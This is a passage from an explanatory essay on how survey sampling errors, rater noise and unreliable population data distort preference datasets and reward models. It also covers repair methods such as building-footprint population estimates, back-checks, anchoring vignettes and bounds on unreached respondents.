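Good statistics help most against false identities. Recruiting people from verified addresses guards against invented respondents but not against dishonest interviewers. NORC, which runs surveys this way, argues in another article that the method protects against fraud. The Venezuelan case shows that this claim goes too far, since that survey sent interviewers to randomly selected areas and still got 460 fake interviews. Verified addresses are still valuable, but they are hard to get where there is no reliable list of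 homes or residents.

A census can also help reveal problems in a finished dataset, but this is harder when the census itself may be wrong. If 12% of a developer's Nigerian raters say they live in Lagos, that is almost twice the state's share of the population in the 2006 census, possibly because some raters gave false locations. But 12% is almost exactly the share implied by the state's own count, so the developer can't tell from these figures whether the raters' locations are false or the census was wrong.

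## How do these errors change a trained model?

Missing people, wrong weights and careless answers all affect a reward model by changing how often one response beats another in its training data. Those win rates don't show which problem occurred, or whether there was a problem at all.

The formula in the first section that turns two scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Lambert starts from a version in which each response has a strength, s, and wins in proportion to it:

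P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Writing each strength as e^r gives the version with scores. Turning the formula around gives the score gap that a reward model should learn if a share p of people choose A:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 80% gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Only the gap affects the probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

### What random mistakes do

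Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but raters pick the response they like less a fifth of the time because they are tired or have misread the prompt. Four fifths of A's supporters still choose A (64% of all answers), and a fifth of the others choose it by mistake (4%). A therefore wins 68% of the comparisons, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

If raters flip a share ε of their answers, A's observed share is

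½ + (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

At ε = 0.2, A's share of the comparisons falls from 80% to 68%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. A developer then needs nearly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is the favourite. At ε = 0.5, the comparisons contain no information about whether people prefer A, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. At any lower rate, A still wins, and more data can make up for the noise, though it can't correct a wrong population share.

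Experiments with reward models broadly agree with this arithmetic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noisy choices that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely, and the researchers suspect that learning from noisy labels needs more data to stabilize. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on corrupted labels and tested them on a standard benchmark. Accuracy fell gradually as random noise increased, from 84% with clean labels to 53%, close to guessing, when every label was random. Accuracy on safety questions held up best, staying at or above 74% until the labels were completely random, probably because people's preferences about safety are clearer.

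Errors can more easily reverse the result on questions about values when opinion is closely divided. If a country splits 55 to 45 and raters flip a fifth of their answers, the split looks like 53 to 47. With 100 independent comparisons, the less popular response would win more of them about a quarter of the time.

Estimates of the noise in real datasets vary widely. According to the guide to agentic AI, error rates of 5% to 20% cover most cases. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. For HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human ratings from Anthropic, it flagged 39%.

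The higher figures probably include a lot of honest disagreement. If 40% of people sincerely prefer response B, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice will contradict 40% of the labels. Software that looks for unexpected answers can't easily distinguish a careless rater from one who belongs to a minority.

### A noisier group loses influence

Random mistakes can also reverse a result if one group makes more of them. Suppose groups A and B each supply half of the comparisons. In group A, 65% prefer response X, and in group B, 70% prefer response Y. Y then wins 52.5% of the combined comparisons.

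Suppose group B's raters read in their third language and flip a quarter of their answers. Their support for Y appears to fall from 70% to 60%, and X wins 52.5% of the combined comparisons. The reward model learns to score X higher, although most people prefer Y. Weighting the answers to match a perfect census wouldn't help, because both groups already have the right share.

This example is invented, but raters' consistency can be related to their opinions in real data. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, less consistent raters gave lower harm scores.

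Mistakes can also depend on the topic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flipped preference as depending on the prompt and the two responses, which is more realistic than a single error rate. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response that criticises their government, but half of them are afraid to say so and choose the other response. The critical response will win only 40% of the comparisons, and more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

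The next stage of training can turn a narrow majority into a large one. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. In theory, if training runs until it finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of one response against another by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose X and Y were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, a common value. The tuned model will choose X 27% of the time if X wins 47.5% of the comparisons, and 73% of the time if X wins 52.5%. Group B's mistakes, which changed X's share of wins by five percentage points, could therefore change how often the model chooses X by 46 points. Noise hardly matters at this stage when there is a clear majority, because the model would choose A more than 99.9% of the time whether A won 80% or 68% of the comparisons.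 Real training usually stops before it reaches this theoretical result, so the changes should be smaller in practice.

### Do different raters produce different models?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, so quantity can't explain the results. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models tuned on White and Black raters' responses was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those tuned on men's.

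Technical choices had larger effects. Keeping every rater's answer reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority verdict, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. A developer could therefore recruit the right people and still lose much of their feedback by combining their ratings badly. We can't tell from the study how much a model would change if a Nigerian sample included more farmers, because the raters came from two rich countries and the study covered only one subject.

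Preference data can teach a model a value only if the two responses being compared differ on that value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. At many points during training, they recorded whether models' answers took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on each topic.

The biggest changes came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before a model sees any preference data, when it learns to imitate example responses. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers on immigration after training on real conversations with an earlier chatbot. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration after training on a different set of examples.

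Tuning on a popular preference dataset usually changed the models' values less, because the chosen and rejected responses tended to take the same position. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but that is a little too strong, since one method made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive. Preference tuning did change the models' values when they used a dataset they had built with clearly different positions in the two responses.

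If a developer's raters are all graduates, their choices between two pasta recipes may have little effect on the model's politics. The same sample could do more harm in PLURAL, the survey-based dataset whose pairs are designed to contrast opposing values. The people who write the example responses for supervised fine-tuning may matter more than either group of raters, though Bhatia and colleagues did not compare writers from different countries.

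Large differences in people's preferences don't always follow national borders. In Meta's Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues scored people's choices on two dimensions that explain many differences between countries in the World Values Survey. For everyday prompts, these dimensions did not explain differences between the five countries studied, but people within each country varied a lot. For such prompts, representing each country's population accurately may matter more than getting the right mix of countries.

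### What training does to differences between countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before this training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. All the models tested made this switch from Nigeria to the United States, and they also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordan and China. They showed no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

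A shortage of Nigerian raters can't directly explain most of these results, because three of the four chatbots were trained on the judgements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, instead of those of human raters. GPT-4's judgements may reflect the people who trained it, but the study couldn't test that.

Ryan and colleagues also found that errors in a reward model don't always carry over to the language model. They used the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling to score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the chatbot tuned with this reward model kept roughly the same preferences as the base model. The researchers attribute this to such questions not coming up during tuning, so the reward model didn't affect the answers.

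These are old models, but more recent ones still tend towards American values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries and found them closest to the United States. Asking the models to answer as people from each country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight, but the United States was still the closest match. The study measured finished models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible.

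PLURAL tests more directly whether survey data can move a model towards a particular country. Agarwal and colleagues tuned separate copies of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. Each copy then answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of middle managers.

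Tuning reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. People from India and Japan also judged the tuned model's responses more typical of their country's values than the original model's, with probabilities of 72% and 71%. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so these figures probably overstate how often people would notice a difference.

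The tuned models were much more alike than the countries. On average, two countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart, while two tuned models were 0.089 points apart, so DPO kept about 18% of the variation. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 23% after one pass and 30% after two. The data therefore contained more information about national differences than DPO kept.

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the improvement was specific to one country. Tuning reduced the Indian model's distance from India's profile from 1.304 points to 0.943. If a model tuned for another country was 0.089 points from the Indian one, it was at most 1.032 points from India's profile, which is still 21% closer than the untuned model. On this estimate, at least three quarters of the Indian model's improvement came from a change the models shared. This is an inference from averages, because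 Agarwal and colleagues don't report testing one country's model against another country's profile.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (*Aligned but Flattened*, 2026) found a similar loss when they trained single models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Tajikistan. They told each of six models to answer as a particular person, such as a married woman with a certain education in a certain region. Supervised fine-tuning brought every model's answers closer to those of real respondents, but it also made the answers for different countries more alike. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterward.

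The tuned models often gave everyone the same answer. More than half of the human respondents said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat, but nearly all the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. For one Nigerian persona, tuning made every family of models less accurate, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 51.5 to 37.6 out of 100. One persona is weak evidence about Nigerians in general, but it shows that a better average score can hide a large loss for some people.

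Reward models can also be poor at learning what is distinctive about a country. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an anonymous draft, tuned a general reward model separately on PRISM ratings from each of seven countries. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, but it fell for South Africa, the only African country. On pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned models were right only 27% of the time.

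Some of those disagreements were probably mistakes. One PRISM participant, for example, preferred an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. Suppose a country's people truly disagree with the general model on 10 of 100 pairs, and raters choose the wrong answer by mistake on a fifth of all pairs. The data will contain 26 disagreements, of which only eight are genuine. A training method that ignores most of the 26 will avoid many mistakes, but it will also miss most of the country's real disagreements with the general model.

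### When the test has the same error

In the hypothetical country from the first section, 60% of adults prefer response A, but only 44% do in a dataset with too few rural people. If a developer both trains and tests on this dataset, a model that predicts 44% will get a perfect score, while one that correctly predicts 60% will appear to be 16 points off.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang used different respondents for training and testing, which guards against a model that merely memorises individual answers. But if a survey never reached a region, that region will be missing from both groups, so the split doesn't solve the problem. The problem may be widespread, because researchers train models on the World Values Survey, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes as an established benchmark for comparing models against different cultures.

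PLURAL's test against GLOBE is better in this respect because it uses different questions and different people, so a model can't get a good score just by copying the original survey's errors. But GLOBE's scores came from more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. If the survey behind PLURAL reached too many educated people in Zimbabwe, comparing the model with Zimbabwean managers could make that error look like an improvement.

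GPT-5 Mini was one of three language models that wrote PLURAL's examples, and it also graded the tuned models' answers, so it might give higher scores to responses that resemble its own writing. Agarwal and colleagues checked its scores against those of two other language models and found close agreement, but one of those models was a version of DeepSeek-v3.2, which had also written some of the examples.

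For India, training on about 5,000 examples based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on the same number based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7.0%. The same three models wrote both sets, so a preference for GPT-5 Mini's style can't easily explain the difference.

The human evaluators provided another check, but they weren't representative of their countries either. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. It should help that they judged what was typical of India rather than what they preferred themselves, but young urban men may have a poor idea of what older village women value.

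### Do input errors matter if training erases the differences?

If training keeps only 18% of the variation between countries, most of the error in a single country's data may disappear too. If poor sampling moves a country's target by 10 points, and training shrinks this error as much as it shrinks real differences between countries, the tuned model would move by less than two points with DPO and by three with two passes of supervised fine-tuning. A developer could reasonably decide to improve the training method before paying for a better sample.

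This is a good argument about small errors in one country, at least for now. But a method that kept all the variation would also keep the whole 10-point error. In PLURAL, changing the method and adding a second pass through the data raised the share of variation kept from 18% to 30%, without any new survey. Better training could therefore quickly make old sampling errors more important. This is a prediction based on arithmetic, since none of these studies added a known sampling error to a country's data and measured how much reached the model.

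The argument is much weaker for errors that many countries share. The 18% figure measures only the differences between the tuned models, not the change they share. If online recruitment misses rural people in every country, the resulting error is mostly part of that shared change, which training seems to preserve better. In PLURAL, the shared change probably accounts for most of India's improvement.

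Flattening can also make some errors larger. Suppose a model always gives the most popular answer. If 60% of a country prefers A but the sample puts the figure at 44%, the model will choose B every time. Smaller errors may have no effect. The model will give the same answer whether a survey puts support for a policy at 52% or 56.5%, because both are majorities.

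## Which methods repair or limit the errors?

A developer who can't wait for a new census can look for better population figures, check answers more carefully, or make more modest claims, but none of these methods can recover the views of people nobody has asked.

### Estimating population from buildings

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has no recent census, but satellite images show most of its buildings. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (Boo, Darin and colleagues, 2022) uses such images to estimate the population of five western provinces. Survey teams had counted the people in 926 small areas. The researchers dropped 21 of these because the teams had missed too many people or the images showed no buildings. From the rest, they estimated the number of people per hectare of building, separately for urban and rural areas in each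 province, and adjusted for features such as building size. They then applied these densities to the buildings in every square about 100 metres wide.

Suppose teams count 2,500 people in areas with 10 hectares of buildings, or 250 people per hectare. If the province has 4,000 hectares of buildings, its population is about 1 million. If software misses a fifth of the buildings everywhere, it finds 8 hectares in the counted areas and 3,200 in the province. The calculated density rises to 312.5 people per hectare, and the estimate is still 1 million. But if the software misses a fifth of the buildings only outside the counted areas, the estimate falls to about 800,000.

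Boo and colleagues found that clouds and smoke had hidden buildings in some crowded rural areas. To test their model, they repeatedly left out a tenth of the counted areas and predicted those areas' populations from the rest. The predictions accounted for 79% of the variation between areas, with an average error of 29%. Such errors partly cancel out in a province's total. About 90% of the true counts fell within ranges that should have contained 95%, so the ranges were slightly too narrow.

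Boo, Darin and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling public health data gaps through Bayesian high-resolution population estimation*, also allowed for errors in the building data. They estimated the 2024 population of another Congolese province, Kasaï-Oriental, at 4.1 million, with a 95% range from 3.4 to 4.8 million. If the rest of the country has 96 million people, a national survey of 1,200 people should include between 41 and 57 interviews in Kasaï-Oriental. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the uncertainty is much greater for small areas. In one of them, the range ran from 5,026 to 21,289 people.

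The fieldwork took about two months and should have cost far less than a full count, though insecurity and natural hazards still hindered it. Developers can use the published estimates for free, but buildings don't show which languages people speak or how long they went to school. The 2022 model did estimate age and sex, but only for whole provinces.

Colombia offers a stronger test because its 2018 census was good. *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts* (Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, 2025) compared estimates from satellite maps with census counts in 319,837 small areas where the census had reached at least 95% of people. Maps of individual buildings worked better than coarser maps, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Can satellite maps accurately count people where censuses are missing*. Estimates were more accurate for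 whole municipalities than for small areas, and least accurate in sparsely populated and densely forested regions. Counting more sample areas improved average accuracy only modestly. The test may overstate the method's accuracy because it left out the areas that census workers had found hardest to cover.

### What dams revealed about population maps

The makers of most global population maps start from census totals for districts rather than sample counts. They spread these totals over small squares, often using satellite images and other data to estimate where people live. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five of these maps against records of people displaced by dams. They laid the outlines of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries over maps for five to nine years before each dam's completion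 and added up the people the maps showed there.

All five maps showed fewer people than the dam authorities had reported, by between 53% for WorldPop's map and 84% for the European Commission's GHS-POP. Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the most accurate map underestimated the rural population by half, and asked whether censuses were also missing many rural people.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted*, calculate that an error of this size would mean between 1 and 2.6 billion uncounted people, and they give several reasons for doubt. One concerns a German reservoir project that took almost 30 years, where the authorities bought the settlements early on. A map from ten years before completion therefore correctly showed few people. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and found that their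 results held, but even those maps are too late for a 30-year project.

Another German reservoir displaced only about 13 people, so a map that showed seven would be wrong by almost half. This is a good objection to the study's result for Germany, but it hardly affects the main figures, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues added up the people at all the dams before calculating a percentage.

China had 203 of the 307 reservoirs. Excluding China changed the overall result little, but WorldPop's shortfall grew from 53% to 71%, and the shortfall of another map, GRUMP, shrank from 67% to 12%. The study is therefore a poor guide to which map is best.

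In their *Reply to* the dam study, the mapmakers Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem. The maps treat lakes as unchanging and have no record of buildings that have since disappeared. A map for 2000 may therefore show water where a village stood before the dam, and put the villagers in nearby squares. The mapmakers estimate that reservoirs cause such errors for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

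WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to five kilometres from the reservoirs. Maps that rely on the same census can agree and still be wrong, which weakens this evidence. But Láng-Ritter's team has since accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging in a note on Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* that censuses may have counted people whom the maps put in the wrong place.

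The dam study is therefore poor evidence that censuses miss half of all rural people, but it shows that maps can be badly wrong about individual villages. It also stops at 2010, and newer maps may be better, since WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010.

These errors affect which villages a survey team visits, but they don't change a province's quota if the map misplaces people only within that province. Suppose Awa's village has 200 adults, but the map shows 50 there and puts the other 150 in a nearby town. The village has a quarter of its proper chance of selection. Interviewers who go there can count the homes and correct the weights, but they will never visit a village that the map shows as empty.

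### Drawing a sample from a map

Despite these errors, a recent map can be a better sampling frame than an old census. Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues (2020) report in *Gridded population survey sampling* that since 2000 the average household survey in poorer countries had used a seven-year-old frame, and that some surveys in Congo had used one 30 years old. They found 43 surveys in 29 countries that drew their samples from population maps instead, including a national survey of 6,284 households in Somalia in 2017.

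*GridSample* describes free software that picks map squares at random, giving squares with more people a higher chance, and then adds neighbouring squares until each cluster has enough people for interviewers to survey. In a trial modelled on Rwanda's 2010 Demographic and Health Survey, it produced 75 urban and 405 rural clusters, close to the original survey's 79 and 413.

If the map is based on a faulty census, the sample will have the same faults. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level* (Thomson, Leasure and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of census errors in poorer countries and found an average undercount of 46% in slums, compared with 6% in other urban areas and 7% in rural ones. The slum figure is uncertain because individual estimates ranged from 5% to 100%.

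They also built an artificial population for Khomas, the region around Namibia's capital, in which 36% of households were in slums in 2016. In a simulated census from 15 years earlier that missed 30% of slum households and 5% of the others, only 18% of households were in slums. A survey based on that census would include about half as many slum households as it should. Maps made from the simulated censuses had large errors in individual squares, especially in slums, mainly because the method averages population density over large areas before estimating it for small ones.

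*Evaluating Geospatial Sampling Frames with a Novel Field Census* (Hamre, Dismer and colleagues, 2024) compared three sampling frames with a full count of two districts in Haiti. In 2017, 35 pairs of interviewers spent three weeks counting 121,593 people there. Projections from the 2003 census gave 120,450, which was 1% too low. A global population map was 34% too high, and an estimate from buildings that students had marked by hand on satellite images was 23% too low.

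The old census nevertheless gave the worst estimates for individual squares, and the buildings marked by the students gave the best, particularly in rural areas. Accuracy for individual squares matters more than accuracy for the total when choosing where to interview people. The students needed 138.5 hours, while the full count took about 1,500 working days, assuming every interviewer worked every day. But 9.7% of the structures that interviewers found were more than 30 metres from any building the students had marked. Hamre and colleagues recommend planning for homes that satellite images don't show. Marking buildings by hand also isn't practical for a whole country.

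Governments with good registers can use them to make censuses cheaper. Turkey cut the cost of its census from $48.3 million in 2000 to $13.9 million in 2011 by combining registers with a traditional count, according to Espey and colleagues. This approach doesn't help countries whose registers miss many births and deaths.

### Going back to check

In a back-check, a supervisor visits some of the interviewed homes to confirm that the interviews took place and to repeat a few questions. Suppose an interviewer does 40 interviews and invents ten. If the supervisor visits four of the homes at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 70%. If the interviewer invents only two, the chance falls to 19%. Small amounts of cheating can therefore escape notice, but they do less harm.

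Checking recordings costs less than visiting homes. The interviewer's tablet can record part of each conversation, with the respondent's consent, and a supervisor can hear whether two people are speaking and whether the interviewer reads the question properly. Recordings helped to expose the fake interviews in Venezuela. Listening to three minutes of each of 1,200 interviews takes 60 hours and requires staff who speak every language in the survey. Nervous respondents may also be less honest when recorded.

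Repeated questions can also correct for honest mistakes. In an example from the previous section, 70% of group B preferred response Y, but its members flipped a quarter of their answers, so only 60% appeared to prefer Y. If a developer asks some of them again and they make mistakes independently at the same rate, ε, the two answers will differ in a share of cases equal to

2 × ε × (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.25, 37.5% of the pairs will differ. The developer can work backwards from 37.5% to the error rate of 25%, and then from the observed 60% to the true share:

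0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.7

This moves the combined result back to Y, the response most people prefer. The method doesn't work if people remember and repeat their first answer, or if they are afraid to tell the truth both times. People may also change their minds between visits, so questions about stable facts, such as schooling, give a clearer measure of errors.

### Comparing people's rating scales

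An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that everyone rates on the same scale as their own situation. The ratings show how each person uses the scale.

Suppose Awa and an office worker in Paris named Lucas rate how helpful their usual chatbot is from 1 to 5. Awa gives it 4 and Lucas 3. Both then rate two invented cases in which someone asks how long to boil water to make it safe. In the first, the chatbot explains why clean water matters but gives no time. In the second, it gives the right time but buries it in a long answer.

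| | Own chatbot | First case | Second case | Position of own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awa | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between the two cases |
| Lucas | 3 | 1 | 2 | Better than both cases |

Awa's score is higher, but she places her chatbot below the second case, while Lucas places his above it. Judged against the same cases, Lucas is more satisfied. To compare many people, researchers can replace each score with its position relative to the two cases. A score below the first case becomes 1, a tie with it 2, a score between the cases 3, a tie with the second case 4, and a higher score 5. Awa gets 3 and Lucas 5.

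The adjustment can make a large difference. When Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for the vignettes reversed the order.

The method works only if each person uses the scale the same way for the invented cases as for themselves, and everyone understands the cases the same way. Awa may consider the missing boiling time less serious than Lucas does because she boils her water every day and knows how long it takes. If so, her higher rating reflects a different view of the case, and the adjustment will wrongly treat it as a different use of the scale.

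Vignettes add at least one or two questions per scale, and translators have to keep the cases equivalent in every language. Vignettes are unnecessary if a developer only wants to know which of two responses each person prefers. They are more useful for ratings of harm or helpfulness, though they provide no information about people outside the sample.

### Asking a model instead

Simulating respondents with a language model costs very little, so developers may be tempted to do it where surveys are expensive or dangerous. Training on survey answers brought models closer to real respondents in recent tests by Suh and colleagues and by Zhang, Xu and Zhang. But in the test by Zhang, Xu and Zhang, which included Nigeria and Morocco, the training also made the simulated answers too alike, so such models could be particularly poor at finding minority views.

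These tests need real answers to compare with, so researchers can run them only where somebody has done a survey. Countries and regions without surveys probably differ from the rest in ways that matter. They may have more fighting and fewer roads, and fewer people there may write online, which gives a model less to learn from. A model may also do well on a published survey because its training data included the results, an advantage it wouldn't have where no survey took place.

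Suppose 70% of urban people and 40% of rural people approve of a policy, but surveys have reached only towns. A model that predicts 70% approval everywhere will pass a test on new urban respondents but overestimate rural approval by 30 points. Leaving a whole region out of the training data is a harder test than leaving out random individuals. But interviewers could reach that region, so the result may not apply to places they couldn't reach. The satellite estimates have the same weakness, although satellites do photograph the villages that interviewers can't visit.

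A safer approach uses the model together with real interviews. Suppose a model predicts that 62% of 10,000 adults, chosen to match the population, approve of the policy. The developer also interviews 300 of them. The model predicted 60% approval in this group, but only 52% approve. The model was eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is:

62 + (52 − 60) = 54%

If the model predicts individual answers well, this estimate can be more precise than one from the 300 interviews alone. But if those interviews leave out the northern villages, the developer has no evidence that the correction applies there.

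### Stating what the data can't settle

Suppose interviewers can't reach 30% of a country's adults, and 60% of the others prefer response X. Those supporters make up 42% of all adults (0.7 × 60). If nobody in the unreached group prefers X, the true share is 42%. If everyone in that group does, it is 72%. In general, if a share u is out of reach and a share p of the rest prefer X, the true share lies between

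(1 − u) × p and (1 − u) × p + u

The range is always as wide as the unreached share, u, so interviewing more of the people who are easy to reach doesn't narrow it. Sampling error and doubts about the census widen it. For example, if the unreached share could be anything from 20% to 40%, the range is 36% to 76%.

A developer can narrow the range by making assumptions:

| Assumption about the unreached adults | True share preferring X |
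|---|---|
| None | 42–72% |
| Their support is within 20 points of the others' | 54–66% |
| Their support is no higher than the others' | 42–60% |
| Both | 54–60% |

The second row assumes that between 40% and 80% of the unreached group supports X, which adds 12 to 24 points to the 42 and gives X a majority. Without any assumption, X has a majority unless fewer than about 27% of the unreached adults prefer it. This threshold is often more useful than a single estimate, because readers can judge whether such low support is plausible.

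The assumptions need evidence, and one source is the people who were hardest to find, such as those interviewers reached only on a third visit. If they answer much like everyone else, a 20-point limit looks more reasonable, though people who never answer may still differ. The surest way to narrow the range is to reach more of the unreached group. If interviewers reach two thirds of it, only 10% of adults remain unknown, and the range is 10 points wide.

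Developers should also publish the source and date of every population benchmark. Hadfield and Konya do this for their index, so readers can tell that its religious shares date from 2010. Developers should date the underlying data as well as the estimate, because the data may be older. The 2024 estimate for Kasaï-Oriental, for example, combines buildings mapped in 2024 with people counted in 2021.

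A useful description would also cover whether the statistics office adjusted the census for people it missed, and which groups the sampling frame left out. Where two benchmarks differ, as they do for Lagos, the developer can publish the result with each. This takes almost no extra work and lets others reweight the data when a new census comes out, though it doesn't correct the error.

Hadfield and Konya's diversity score can help reveal missing groups. Among groups large enough that a proportional sample should include at least one member, it measures the share that have any respondents. A country's rural population could be one such group. The score is a useful addition to the design effect, which doesn't account for groups with no respondents.

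### A few careful surveys or many small samples?

Suppose a developer can afford 6,000 interviews in a region with 50 countries. It could interview 1,200 people in each of five countries or 120 people in each of the 50. With simple random samples, the margin of error for a single country is about 3 percentage points with 1,200 interviews and 9 with 120. Anyone who wants to compare regions or language groups within a country needs the larger samples.

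Small samples from every country give a better estimate of the average across countries than samples from only a few. If true support for a response has a standard deviation of 15 points across 50 countries, the average of five randomly chosen countries will typically be about 6 points from the average of all 50. Sampling 120 people in every country reduces the typical error to less than one point. A small sample can also reveal that a country is very different from its neighbours, which a developer would not learn by leaving it out.

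This comparison assumes that both kinds of sample are equally free of bias, but a developer who wants answers from 50 countries will usually recruit online. If online recruitment shifts every country's result by more than about 6 points in the same direction, the small samples lose their advantage even for the average. The large online vaccination surveys in the United States and India were wrong by 14 to 37 points. Careful surveys can also be badly wrong, as CVoter's was in India, but Afrobarometer's much larger effective sample size suggests that face-to-face interviews give a developer far more information than a small online survey.

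Careful surveys are expensive. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last five-year US contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys was worth $237 million. It argues that local institutions should lead future surveys, partly because this could lower costs. These institutions could also choose questions that matter in their own countries, but they would still need common standards, or the results from different countries would be hard to compare.

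As a compromise, Hadfield and Konya suggest dividing interviews between countries in proportion to the square root of each country's population. If 1,200 interviews cover only Nigeria, with about 230 million people, and Togo, with 8 million, a proportional sample would have about 40 Togolese. The square-root rule raises that to about 189, which makes Togo's estimate much more precise and still leaves about 1,011 interviews for Nigeria. To calculate an average for both countries together, the developer then has to weight each country's results by its population.

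Careful surveys in a few countries are usually better for data labeled with a country's name, because a small online sample can't justify that label. Small samples make more sense for an early search for large differences between countries. A developer can also run both kinds of survey in a few countries and use the differences between their results to correct the online results elsewhere. This works only if online recruitment causes similar errors in each country, but the errors in Facebook's vaccination survey were much larger in India than in the United States.
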